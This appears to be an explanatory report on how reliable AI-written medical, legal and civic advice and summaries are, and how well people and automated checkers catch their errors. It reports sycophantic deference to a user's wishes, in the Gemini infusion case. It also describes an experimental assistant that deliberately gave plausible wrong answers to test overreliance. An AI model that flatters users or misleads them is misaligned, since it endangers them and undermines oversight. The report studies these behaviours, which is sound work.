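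Researchers or doctors wrote up the cases used in those tests. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) used 222 questions of the kind patients ask, on general medicine, women's health and children's health. Physicians rated 5% of Claude's answers as unsafe, compared with 13% for GPT-4o and Llama 3. They found some problem in 21.6% of Claude's answers and 43.2% of Llama's. These models are of the same generation as those in the study by Bean and colleagues, so the rates are weak evidence about current chatbots.

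### Doctors with an AI assistant

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study in which 101 generalist physicians wrote management plans for NOHARM cases. Each physician completed two cases without AI, two with a chat window connected to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. GPT-5.4 was the strongest model on the benchmark at the time (April 2026) when prompted for complete but concise advice.

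The physicians' plans scored higher with access to AI than without it, but the gains were modest, and the physicians with AI still scored below the leading LLMs working alone. This is a direct comparison with human advisers because the physicians and LLMs worked on the same cases and the same grader marked their answers.

Many of the physicians made little use of the assistant. The chat transcripts come from 72 of the 101 physicians, and those 72 sent an average of 1.8 messages per case. Longer conversations didn't lead to better plans. Physicians often left out appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had suggested, and they included some that it had missed. If the physicians had added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either set of plans alone.

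Some of the recommendations they left out may not have been mistakes, because the scoring rewards complete plans and a doctor may reasonably write down only the main steps. Physicians who actually used AI scored well above those who didn't, but this gap is weaker evidence than the randomised comparison, because the physicians who chose to use it may have been more skilled or may have used it on different kinds of cases.

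In the experiment by Bean and colleagues, too, good advice appeared on the screen, but participants left it out of their final answers. The doctors improved with AI, but the public did not. Medical training probably makes it easier to recognise the suggestions worth keeping. GPT-5.4 is also a much stronger model than the three the public used, so a study of lay users with a current model could turn out differently.

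### Rules for another place or another time

Advice can cite a real rule that doesn't apply to the person asking. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that the reliability of a legal claim depends on the jurisdiction, the date, the court and the stage of the proceedings, so a genuine source isn't enough to make the claim reliable. The same problem affects everyday questions, such as whether someone has to pay for a prescription. The answer is probably yes if they live in England and no if they live in Scotland, where prescriptions are free.

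*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (October 2026), by the UK fact-checking charity Full Fact, found this error in current chatbots. Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks, and its staff assessed the answers to 22 of the questions, on topics that included voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* (2026) reports that five models were tested.

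Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But when rules differed between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, several models presented a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere in the UK.

This mistake is easy to miss because the chatbot described the English rule correctly and its answer left out only where the rule applies. Someone in Wales who looks up the rule will find that it exists and matches the description.

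AI advice can also give a general rule without the exceptions that depend on the person. The UK consumer group Which? found that Microsoft's Copilot wrongly advised users that they were always entitled to a full refund for a cancelled or delayed flight. ChatGPT advised that travel insurance was mandatory for visits to Europe's Schengen area, but that requirement applies to people who travel on a visa, which UK residents don't need.

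Full Fact also found that some chatbots gave old figures or described old policies without indicating that newer ones had replaced them. An outdated answer about a benefit or a right could lead someone to claim something they aren't entitled to or miss something they are.

The same thing happened when Which? asked AI tools about personal finance. Copilot and Google's AI Overviews gave capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024. ChatGPT referred people looking for a lost pension to the Pensions Advisory Service, which no longer exists. Overall accuracy ranged from 58% for ChatGPT and Perplexity to 67% for Gemini. The exact versions of the tools matter here, because an assistant that searches the web well should find a new tax rate.

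Web search doesn't guarantee up-to-date advice. An old page can stay online long after the rule has changed, and it may match the user's question better than the page that announces the change. A model also needs some sign that its first answer may be out of date.

A chatbot may give a different answer when asked the same question again. Full Fact found that some chatbots were inconsistent over time, and one stopped giving a coherent answer. The Open Data Institute (ODI) found that models' answers about UK public services varied greatly in quality, with a long tail of poor ones. Giving the models examples to follow made their answers shorter and less accurate. Most people ask a question like this once, so some will get only a poor answer even from a model with a good average score.

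### Legal research tools

Legal AI tools search statutes and court decisions before they answer, which should help them find the right rule. In 2024, *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) found that Lexis+ AI answered 65% of test questions accurately and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research 42%. The products have since changed, and beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution about applying those results to current versions. It also reports that in April 2026 a US appeals court found errors in a brief a lawyer had prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel.

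A more recent test, *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), concentrated on differences between states, using 1,647 yes-or-no questions about US unemployment insurance. One type of question was whether a state can recover overpaid food stamps from a person's unemployment benefits. Alabama's law allows this, but Alaska's does not. Westlaw's tool answered yes for both, citing unrelated sections for Alaska, and Lexis+ AI left Alabama off its list of states that allow it.

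The researchers compared the two commercial tools with STARA, a research system that some of them had helped build. They took the correct answers from a survey by attorneys at the US Department of Labor.

| Tool | Accuracy | Share of existing provisions found | Share of "yes" answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 91% | 50% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 29% | 69% |
| STARA | 83% | 87% | 76% |

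The two commercial tools have similar accuracy but make opposite errors. Westlaw's tool found most of the provisions but reported many that didn't exist. Lexis+ AI missed more than two-thirds of the real provisions. A lawyer using Westlaw's tool would waste time checking false leads, while one using Lexis+ AI might never learn that a relevant law existed.

Westlaw's tool was at some disadvantage because it accepts only 300 characters per query, so the researchers had to cut most of the background from each question. Its users face the same limit, however.

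The human survey also contained errors. A team of federal attorneys takes more than six months to compile it, but for one type of programme, which helps unemployed people start a business, it listed ten states and missed another five. When Afane and colleagues corrected for such gaps, STARA's accuracy rose to 92%. They didn't rescore the commercial tools, so the 92% isn't comparable with the other scores. The same correction might help Westlaw's tool, which often answered yes, and hurt Lexis+ AI, which often answered no.

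Other research has found that AI tools scored higher than lawyers. Vals AI's *VLAIR* compared ChatGPT and three specialised products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, with lawyers from a US firm who worked without generative AI. In July 2025, each answered 200 legal research questions that large law firms helped write. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what produced them. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources for 40%, and clarity and presentation for 10%.

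The AI products scored 74% to 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, the products scored 78% to 81% and the lawyers averaged 71%, according to an account on Xira. The products beat the lawyers on three-quarters of the questions, by an average of 31 percentage points. Where the lawyers won, they led by an average of nine points.

However, the lawyers had fewer scores of zero. Vals AI suggests that the lawyers' answers were often correct but too short to include everything in the reference answer. They also did better on four of the ten types of question, and the evaluation found they had an advantage where a question needed context or judgement.

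Much of the gap between these scores and the 58% and 64% from the unemployment study probably comes from the questions. Only 14 of the questions in the Vals AI study required more than one jurisdiction's law, and the average score on those was 14 points lower. ChatGPT was the only participant whose score didn't fall. The studies also tested different products, since neither Westlaw nor Lexis took part in the Vals AI study.

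The Vals AI study also left out some of the hardest parts of giving advice. The questions indicated which jurisdiction's law to search, and nobody could ask a follow-up question. Clients rarely present their problems that way. Participating companies could withdraw their products before publication, and at least one of them is a Vals AI customer, so the results may make the products look somewhat better than they are.

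ChatGPT cited worse sources than the specialised legal products overall, but did better on questions that needed the latest information. It searches the open web, whereas the legal products often search only their own databases. This makes them less likely to cite a bad source, but can mean they rely on an outdated rule.

*From Process to Evidence* (2026) reports that there are still few studies of legal AI, and that each covers particular tools and tasks at one point in time. In one, law professors generally preferred AI answers about contract law to answers from other professors. That result is striking for teaching, but it doesn't show how often the AI would give a client the wrong advice.

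### Accepting the user's account

People often include a mistake in their question. If a user says he has sprained his ankle, a chatbot may explain how to treat a sprain without mentioning that the ankle might be fractured. Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with its user "sycophancy", but a model can also accept a false premise because the user gave it no other information.

*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that mistaken premises are a particular danger for people who go to court without a lawyer, because they may describe their case in everyday terms or rely on a popular misconception about the law. According to the paper, the most worrying outcome, and probably the most likely, is that a model bases its answer on the mistaken premise. The argument is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure how often this happens.

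AI products do sometimes catch errors in a question. One question in the Vals AI study named the wrong jurisdiction by mistake, and three of the four AI products noticed and answered under the correct law, as did the lawyers. Vals AI excluded the question from its results because of the mistake. This is weak evidence, since a single question can't establish a rate, and a wrong jurisdiction is probably easier to detect than a wrong account of what happened, because the rest of the question can reveal it.

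A user's wishes can also lead a model to give wrong advice. In one NOHARM case, a woman with advanced skin cancer had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug, but wanted to continue the treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose, involving her cancer specialist and referring her urgently to an allergist. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro cited her wishes and a lack of alternatives, and recommended giving the next dose as a slower infusion with extra medication.

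Wu and colleagues present this as an example of a weaker answer. A patient's wishes should influence her treatment, but they don't make another infusion safer. The example doesn't show whether Gemini would have given different advice if she had wanted to stop. To test that, researchers would need to change only her stated preference and compare the answers.

Personal disputes are harder to test in this way because there may be no independent record. Suppose Reyes writes that his coach made him play in worn boots, and asks whether he should leave the team. The coach may remember offering him a new pair. The same answer supporting Reyes could be good advice if his account is complete and bad advice if it isn't. The model could do better by asking what the coach said, or by making its recommendation depend on that.

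## Why checking these outputs takes so much work

A computer can check some AI outputs with almost no human effort. In Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs, a small program confirms that every step follows from earlier ones, however long the proof is. A person still has to check that the formal statement means what it should, but the statement may be only a few lines long. For code, a test suite runs the program on many inputs and compares the results with the correct ones. Nothing as reliable exists for a summary, a research report or a recommendation, so the reader has to do most of the checking.

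Mathematics can also take a lot of work to check when nobody has written the argument in such a language. In *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026), researchers used GPT-5.4 Pro to settle a question about AdaBoost, a machine-learning algorithm. The result was correct and certified, but they found that the AI had mostly shifted their effort from producing arguments to verifying them.

### Answers that are easier to check than to produce

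Since the 1970s, computer scientists have studied the idea that checking an answer can be easier than finding one. They call it the P versus NP problem, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. In 2024, the blog post *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* applied the idea to generative AI, arguing that an unreliable model is acceptable where checking an answer is far easier than producing it, as with finding the prime factors of a huge number.

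Jason Wei's post *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) uses the term "asymmetry of verification" for the difference in effort between doing a task and checking the result. One of Wei's examples is Sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but moments to check. Wei also notes that checking can be the slower task, since fact-checking an essay may take longer than writing it. The post cites Brandolini's law, an internet adage that refuting nonsense takes ten times as much energy as producing it.

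The law has exceptions. *bullshit asymmetry principle* (2019), a post on a statistics blog, quotes a reader who objected that mathematicians very quickly dismiss obviously wrong proofs. A single fatal flaw is enough to reject a proof, but someone who wants to use a research report has to find all of its serious errors.

Checking a single fact is often easier than finding it. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) found that the model GLM-4.5 needed about 75 tool calls to find an answer to a hard search question, but only 18 to verify one. Similarly, Reyes's coach might need an afternoon to find a trial of ankle braces in footballers, but only a few minutes to check a claim that links to it.

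Without a good link, most of that advantage disappears. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that Sudoku was easier to verify than to solve, but that verifying an answer to a factual question took essentially the same knowledge as answering it. Even when each claim is quick to check, checking a long report takes a lot of work because it contains hundreds of them.

### Omissions

A reader can check whether a summary has added something by taking a sentence from it and looking for support in the source. This doesn't work for omissions, because the summary has no sentence to check. A reader can notice that Reyes's ibuprofen allergy is missing from his summary only by reading the doctor's note or already knowing about the allergy.

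Checking a summary against its source takes seconds when the source is a four-sentence note. But the meeting transcripts that Zhou and colleagues used averaged about 10,000 tokens, or roughly half an hour of reading, which is the time a summary is supposed to save. To check a synthesis, the reader would also have to repeat the search.

Automated checkers have trouble with omissions too. Fox and colleagues had eight versions of an LLM judge score clinical notes, each with and without a single error. The judges gave the flawed note a lower score in 79% to 94% of cases when the error was added or altered text, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission. Guessing would give 50%.

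*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found a similar gap outside medicine. The researchers either added two wrong answers to an answer key or removed two right ones, then had three Qwen2.5 models from 2024 review it. The models caught 71% to 86% of the wrong answers, but the two smaller models restored only 10% and 15% of the missing right answers. The largest restored 37.5%, but it also proposed more than five unnecessary additions for each key that was already complete.

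Checkers do better if they first list what the text should contain. Fox and colleagues had a model list the facts in a consultation and then look for each one in the note. Their more sensitive version still flagged only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, along with 6.2% of those without.

*COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) also starts from a particular fact. It changes that fact in the source, for example by making Reyes allergic to penicillin instead of ibuprofen, and measures how much less probable the same summary becomes under a language model. The probability should fall sharply if the summary mentions the ibuprofen allergy and hardly at all if it doesn't. Depending on the model, this method ranked a summary that contained the fact above one that omitted it 76% to 83% of the time, but somebody still has to decide which facts to test.

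People may not share the judges' weakness in catching omissions. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors caught planted omissions about as often as other errors. For a human reader, the main obstacle may be the time it takes to read the source.

### Errors that read like correct sentences

Many errors don't look odd, so a reader who skims a text and checks only the suspicious parts will miss them. Some do stand out, such as Copilot's answer that described Francis as the current pope and also mentioned his death.

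In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, an AI summary of a simulated patient record mentioned a "decision to escalate diabetes medication due to worsening control". That is a common reason to raise a dose, but according to the full record, the doctor raised it because the patient tolerated the drug. Nobody had yet repeated the blood test that would show whether control had worsened.

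A summary can be wrong by a single word. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* reports a summary that described a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, as "severe" when it was "moderate". Both words fit the sentence, but they can lead to different treatment.

A language model produces true and false sentences by the same process, so smooth writing is poor evidence of accuracy. In Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026), the computer scientist Dan Klein calls these systems "plausibility engines". A reader who can't spot errors by how they sound has to check every claim or a sample of them.

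### The arithmetic of many claims

With *n* independent claims and an error rate of *e* per claim, the chance of at least one error, 1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*, rises quickly with length:

| Error rate per claim | 13 claims | 100 claims | 300 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 3% | 18% | 45% |
| 2% | 23% | 87% | 99.8% |
| 11% | 78% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The formula predicts errors in 78% of the AI Overviews that Xu and colleagues studied, but only about 58% contained one. Part of the gap may arise because the Overviews varied in length. If half of them had 5 claims and half had 21, the average would still be 13, but the formula would predict errors in only 68% of them.

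Clustering could explain the rest. Suppose half of the Overviews had no errors and the other half had an error rate of 22%. The average would still be 11%, but only 48% of Overviews would contain an error. Real errors cluster because claims share causes, such as a misread page or a topic on which the model does badly. For a given average rate, this means fewer texts with errors, but more errors in each of those texts. (The figure could exceed 78% only if models tended to spread their errors evenly, with about one in each text.)

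Errors don't seem to spread much from one sentence to the next when a model writes from memory. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write biographies. A claim was slightly more likely to be false if the one before it was false (a correlation of about 0.1), with no clear effect beyond the next claim. When the researchers made a fact in the first sentence false, the later sentences were about as accurate as before.

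This doesn't rule out clustering, because the correlation compares claims only within the same biography and would not show that some biographies had many more errors than others. A research agent also has more chances to carry an error forward, because it plans its next search from its own notes.

Length can raise the error rate itself. In the same study, the share of correct claims fell from 94.5% in 100-word biographies to 90.5% in 500-word ones, apparently because GPT-4o ran out of facts it could reproduce reliably. An error rate measured on short answers may therefore be too low for a long report, which would make the table's figures too low.

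### How much a sample can show

A reader who can't check every claim can check a random sample. To have a 95% chance of including at least one error, they need to check ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *e*) claims, where *e* is the error rate. At an error rate of 2%, that is 149 claims. In a 300-claim report with exactly six errors, 117 would be enough, because the reader never draws the same claim twice. Either way, they might find only one error and leave the others in place. If they fail to recognise half of the errors they check, they need to check 299 claims instead of 149 to have the same chance of finding one.

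A small sample without errors is weak evidence of a low error rate. If all *k* claims in a sample are correct, the true error rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/*k*), at 95% confidence. For 20 claims this is 13.9%, or about 42 errors in a 300-claim report. Small samples are better at exposing very bad texts. If one claim in five is wrong, a sample of 14 has a 95% chance of including at least one error.

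The same formula applies to whole documents when someone is deciding whether to stop checking a model's work. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, found no errors in 140 short financial briefs by Claude Haiku 5.5. Even that result shows only that the share of briefs with an error was probably below 2.1%.

### Advice without an agreed answer

Two competent people may disagree about whether a piece of advice is good. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) had professionals compare AI and human work on tasks from 44 occupations, and the graders agreed with one another 71% of the time. Most of this work was not advice, and the graders also considered style and formatting, but the result shows how much expert judgements of open-ended work can differ.

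When a question has many acceptable answers, advice is easier to write but can be harder to check. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) explains that a generator needs to produce only one acceptable answer, while a checker has to separate acceptable answers from nearly acceptable ones. For example, a model can easily write a reasonable plan for a sprained ankle, but it is harder to decide whether three days of rest would be as good as a week.

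Checking advice by waiting for its outcome can take too long. Wei's example is a diet of only bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose in seconds but would take years to test.

Preparation can make checking easier. Wei notes that a maths answer is trivial to check with an answer key. The specialists' ratings in NOHARM serve as an answer key for medical advice, since researchers can use them to score any model on the same cases. Patients whose circumstances differ from those cases have no answer key for the advice they receive.

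### When a tool saves time

An AI tool saves time only if

time to generate + time to check + time to repair < time to do the task unaided.

Lijo gives the example of a one-page brief that takes 90 minutes by hand. One analyst checks an AI draft against the original company filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. Another reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six minutes. The second analyst appears to have saved more time but has left the wrong figures in the brief, and somebody else may have to deal with the consequences.

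Checking also limits how much time even a perfect model can save. The tasks in GDPval took experts an average of 404 minutes, and reviewing a model's work took 109. Patwardhan and colleagues assumed that an expert would redo the task from scratch whenever the model's work wasn't good enough. The expected time is then

model time + 109 + (1 − *w*) × 404 minutes,

where *w* is the share of comparisons in which graders preferred the model's work to a human expert's. For GPT-4o, *w* was 12.5%, which gives about 464 minutes, so using it would have been slower than working unaided. For GPT-5, *w* was 39%, which gives about 360 minutes, or 1.12 times the unaided speed. The break-even point is a *w* of about 28%.

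Both models are now old, and a newer one should have a higher *w*. But as long as an expert spends 109 minutes reviewing each output, even an instant and flawless model could make the work only 3.7 times as fast. The estimate for GPT-5 may be too low, because an expert can often repair a draft without starting again. Lijo calculates that the speedup could be from 1.12 to 3.56 times, depending on how long repairs take. Both calculations assume that the reviewer finds every problem.

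At five minutes a claim, checking a research report with 300 claims takes 25 hours, not including time spent looking for omissions. If generating the report takes half an hour, and the reader spends 20 minutes repairing each of six errors, the total is 27.5 hours. Someone who could have written the report in three eight-hour days would lose time by using the tool, but someone who would have needed two working weeks would save most of that time.

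Five minutes may be too little for technical claims. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) spent more than 400 expert-hours checking 944 claims from research reports, or about 25 minutes per claim. That includes several rounds of review, and the researchers deliberately chose important or risky claims. The first round took about two-thirds of the time, or 17 minutes per claim, and at that pace 300 claims would take 85 hours. Some claims took hours each. The checkers' attention faded over long sessions, and they slowed when a report was even slightly outside their specialism.

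Professional fact-checks can take even longer, from 15 minutes to two weeks, according to an article quoted in Nieman Lab's *is the future of fact checking automated* (2022). But a reader can check several claims from the same page together, and many simple claims take only seconds to check.

A better model won't necessarily make checking faster. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that as tasks get larger, human effort stays roughly constant for routine code fixes that a computer can check, but grows for standard reports that a person must review.

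Some reviewers can't check an AI's work properly, however long they spend on it. Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues (2026, *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*) use "oversight asymmetry" for situations in which someone is responsible for checking but lacks the time, knowledge or authority to do it properly. Their evidence on AI-written records comes from a few Reddit threads, so it can't show how common this is. In those threads, health workers said they drafted records faster with AI but then had to check and correct them, and some had to reconstruct clinical reasoning that the draft left out.

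### When a partial check is enough

Checking a claim is worthwhile if the error rate multiplied by the cost of an uncaught error exceeds the time the check takes. At an error rate of 2% and five minutes a claim, the break-even cost is 5 ÷ 0.02 = 250 minutes. A wrong date in a background paragraph will rarely cost anyone four hours, but a wrong drug dose could cost far more. (This ignores repair time and assumes that the check would catch the error.)

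Suppose the coach only needs the 300-claim report to decide whether to buy braces. Perhaps 12 claims matter to him, such as what the main trials found, who took part and what the braces cost. Checking those takes an hour, and he might spend another half-hour searching for trials that the report missed. The other 288 claims may contain five or six errors, but those won't affect his decision. If the club's doctor wanted to turn the report into advice for every player, she would need to check much more of it.

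The first few checks can be the most valuable. Lijo planted one wrong figure in each of several financial briefs and had Claude Sonnet 5.5 review them. The model caught 32% of the errors when it could look up only one of the nine figures, 48% with three lookups and 100% with nine. It did better than chance with one lookup partly because some errors were visible in the draft, such as a figure that appeared under two companies. The test used only 25 flawed drafts for each number of lookups, so the percentages are rough.

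To decide how much to check, a reviewer needs a fair idea of the error rate. In another part of the experiment, 30% of the drafts contained an error. When Lijo gave the reviewing model the true rate, no errors remained in the final briefs. When Lijo instead said the rate was 3%, the model checked about seven fewer figures per brief, and 22.5% of the briefs still had an error. Based on the times given in the instructions, checking fewer figures saved 21 minutes per brief but caused an average of 135 minutes of later work.

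In medicine, *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* suggests that doctors with limited time should focus on what AI notes most often omit. In that study, the most common omissions were patients' social circumstances, normal findings and reported symptoms. Summaries can also be made quicker to check. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* describes summaries of heart failure patients' records that link key details to the original notes. In a pilot study, doctors who relied on these summaries often reviewed records more efficiently, with no loss of accuracy.

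## How well people catch the errors

Even specialists with plenty of time miss many errors in AI-written reports on their own subject. Researchers call the share of errors that a checker finds the detection rate, and they usually measure it by planting known errors.

### Specialists checking reports in their own field

Huang and colleagues timed the experts who checked claims for DeepFact and also measured how often the experts were right. The checkers in the main test were PhD students in fields such as public health and control theory. Each wrote six research questions on topics in which they had published a peer-reviewed paper as first author. Deep research agents from OpenAI and Google and an open-source agent answered the questions. Each student then chose one report from each agent, picking the ones they felt most confident about checking.

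The researchers hid 143 claims with known answers among the 621 that the students checked. They aimed for a ratio of one supported claim to four unsupported ones, and the final set had 23 supported and 120 unsupported. The students knew they had to pass hidden tests to get their full pay, but they didn't know which claims were tests.

Each unsupported claim began as a real sentence from a report. The researchers changed it to introduce an error of a kind they had seen research agents make:

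- **Sourcing:** They swapped two papers on antibiotic resistance, so that each got the credit for the other's finding.
- **Analysis:** They changed "about one ARG per 1,000 bacterial cells" (an ARG is an antibiotic resistance gene) to one in 300.
- **Generalisation:** A study of Duolingo users had found perseverance to be one of several factors associated with better listening scores. The altered sentence made it the primary factor.

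This method takes much less effort than determining whether an ordinary claim is true, because the researchers only had to confirm that their change had made the sentence wrong. For the supported claims, they picked narrow statements, such as a single statistic, that had an explicit citation. An LLM and then a person checked that the citation supported each statement.

Working alone, the students judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly (87 of 143). Someone who marked every claim as unsupported would have scored 84%. That comparison is a little unfair, because the students couldn't have known that most of the hidden claims were false, but it does mean their low score came mainly from missed errors. They caught between 64 of the 120 planted errors (53%), if they judged all 23 supported claims correctly, and 87 (73%), if they judged none of those correctly. The true detection rate was probably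 nearer 53%, because a narrow claim with a good citation is fairly easy to confirm.

The students also reported high confidence in their verdicts, so their doubts would have been a poor guide to which claims to recheck.

A faulty answer key doesn't explain the result, since the students agreed with 99.3% of the official verdicts once the researchers revealed how they had built the hidden claims. The small sample is a better reason for caution, as 15 reports at three per student means only five students. Planted errors may also be harder to spot than natural ones, because a swapped citation sits in an otherwise sound sentence. Only 27% of the other claims in the test were unsupported, and a student who expected errors at about that rate would tend to accept a doubtful claim.

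### Judging an argued case

The same students did much better when they had a specific objection to consider. In a procedure Huang and colleagues call "audit-then-score", the students' verdicts formed the first version of the answer key. An AI agent checked the same claims and had to submit its evidence and reasoning wherever it disagreed with the key. A student compared the agent's case with the existing case for the key's verdict, and changed the key only if the agent's was stronger. The researchers then scored the agent against the revised key.

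They did this three times, with a better agent each time. The second and third were versions of DeepFact-Eval, a checker the researchers built.

| Stage | Agent | Claims needing expert work | Accuracy on hidden claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students alone | None | 621 | 60.8% |
| First audit | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 361 | 80.4% |
| Second audit | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 247 | About 86% |
| Third audit | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 182 | 90.9% |

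The three audits together took about half as much expert time as the first pass.

Huang and colleagues also published a breakdown of who corrected whom. Its totals match the first audit, and its percentages convert to these numbers of hidden claims:

| Student's first verdict | Agent's verdict | Claims | Correct after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
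| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |

The agent was right about 73% of the claims and the students about 61%, but together they reached 80%. In the 63 cases where they disagreed, the students reached the right answer 51 times. They were therefore much better at choosing between two arguments than at finding the errors on their own.

This makes sense because a student reading the altered Duolingo sentence alone has to suspect the word "primary", find the study and read its results. When an agent objects, the student knows which word is in doubt and where the evidence is, and only has to read a paragraph and decide who is right. The physicians in the NOHARM study also had a strong model to use, but it gave them advice instead of objections to a plan they had already written, and they often left out its good suggestions.

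The method's main weakness, shown in the last row of the table, is that it misses mistakes the student and the agent both make. All 16 of these errors survived because there was no disagreement to audit. This could be a serious problem if the checking agent runs on the same model that wrote the report, because the two are likely to misread the same sources.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the agents' arguments, because the study had no group that was told only which claims to reconsider. That information alone may have helped the students a lot. Human judgement may not be essential either. When agents audited one another, the result was also better than the audited agent's own score, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from combining two imperfect checks.

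A reviewer can benefit from settling only some of the disagreements. Huang and colleagues recalculated the results as if the students had audited only a random share of the disputed claims in each round. Accuracy after the third audit would have been 85.3% with half of the claims audited and 76.2% with a quarter.

### When the only record is the reviewer's memory

Some summaries describe events instead of documents. A person who attended a meeting may approve an AI summary of it from memory, and police officers in several US states file reports that software drafted from body-camera audio. Such reviews depend on the witness remembering the event independently of the draft.

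In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (2026), Sim, Eiger and Kohno tested whether reading a faulty summary changes what a witness remembers. To see what AI systems get wrong when they summarise a video, they first had two consumer systems write a total of 20 factual, neutral summaries of two nearly identical 25-second clips. In the clips, animated with the *Grand Theft Auto V* game engine, a red car turns at a junction and hits a pedestrian, who gets up and walks over to the driver. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), 19 of the 20 summaries failed to mention that the car hit the pedestrian. On average, the summaries left out 51.6% of the key details, as the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 reported in *AI摘要恐釀虛假記憶 喬治城大學研究示警法律應用風險* (2026).

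These numbers are too high to apply to video summaries in general. The two clips are nearly identical, so they amount to little more than one test case, and a system that fails to recognise an animated collision once will probably fail again. In *Can LLMs Create Legally Relevant Summaries and Analyses of Videos?* (2025), reviewers judged 64.2% of AI summaries of 120 clips complete and 55% factual. Those results are still poor for use as evidence, but they are much better than 19 failures in 20.

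In the second part of the study, about 330 people watched a video of the accident. Between 24 and 48 hours later, they read an AI-generated summary that was either accurate or misleading, then took a memory test. Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) reports that their accuracy was 84% after an accurate summary and 45% after a misleading one.

The misleading summary may not explain the whole gap of 39 percentage points, because an accurate summary could have refreshed people's memories and raised the 84%. Some participants may also have remembered the video correctly but trusted the text over their own memory. A witness who does this when reviewing a summary still approves the error, as does one whose memory has changed.

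Either way, the witness's approval is no longer independent evidence. Suppose Reyes's coach saw him trip over a loose boot, then two days later read in an AI match report that a tackle brought him down. If the coach remembers a tackle and signs the report, a club official will think that two sources agree, even though the coach's memory partly comes from the report. The coach could guard against this by writing down what he saw before reading the report, or by rewatching the video if there is one.

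Most of the serious failures in the study's 20 summaries were omissions, but its experiment concerned misleading information. It therefore doesn't show that someone who saw a collision will forget having seen it after reading a summary that leaves it out.

### When the source is one click away

People do much better when they can look at the source while they answer, provided they do look. *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Pierri and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 917 people in the UK and US answered questions about short videos on topics such as the 2025 Louvre robbery. One group had only the videos. The others could also ask an assistant based on Gemini 3 Flash. For some of them, the assistant gave correct answers in the first two rounds and then, without warning, plausible but wrong ones in the third.

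In that third round, accuracy fell to about 20% among people who had not watched the part of the video with the answer, 29 to 32 points lower than for people without an assistant. Among those who had watched it, accuracy was only 5 to 9 points lower. Their reported confidence averaged about 4.5 out of 5 whether the assistant was helping or deceiving them.

Participants chose whether to watch, so those who did may have been more careful people. Those who didn't watch had reason to rely on the assistant, because it had been right for two rounds and, when it worked properly, it raised accuracy by 27 to 35 points among people who skipped the relevant part. Relying on it helped on average, which is why so many people had stopped checking by the time it failed. With the deceptive assistant, 45% of answers about the shorter videos and 60% about the longer ones came from people who hadn't seen the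 relevant part.

The watchers also lost far less accuracy than the eyewitnesses in the memory experiment, although both groups had seen the event themselves. This is probably because the watchers had seen it minutes earlier and could replay it. For anyone reviewing a summary, having the source open probably matters more than having read it last week.

Most people who get an answer from a chatbot don't open its sources. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) describes a nationally representative UK study that Ipsos conducted for a publishers' trade body. In the study, 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link in a response. The figure was 34% for a Google search with an AI Overview and 37% for Google's AI Mode, which answers in a chat format.

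These percentages describe what people say they would do, and publishers have an interest in showing that AI reduces their traffic. Even if the percentages are accurate, they overstate how many people check for errors, because someone who clicks one link out of eight may just want to read more about the topic.

A reader catches a bad citation only by opening that link and then noticing the problem:

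share caught = share who open the link × share of those who notice.

If a quarter of readers open the link and half of those notice that the page doesn't support the claim, one reader in eight catches the error. The other seven may be more confident in the claim than if it had no link. Møller and colleagues cite an experiment by Li and Aral, on a representative US sample, in which links and citations made people trust AI search results more, even when the links were wrong or invented.

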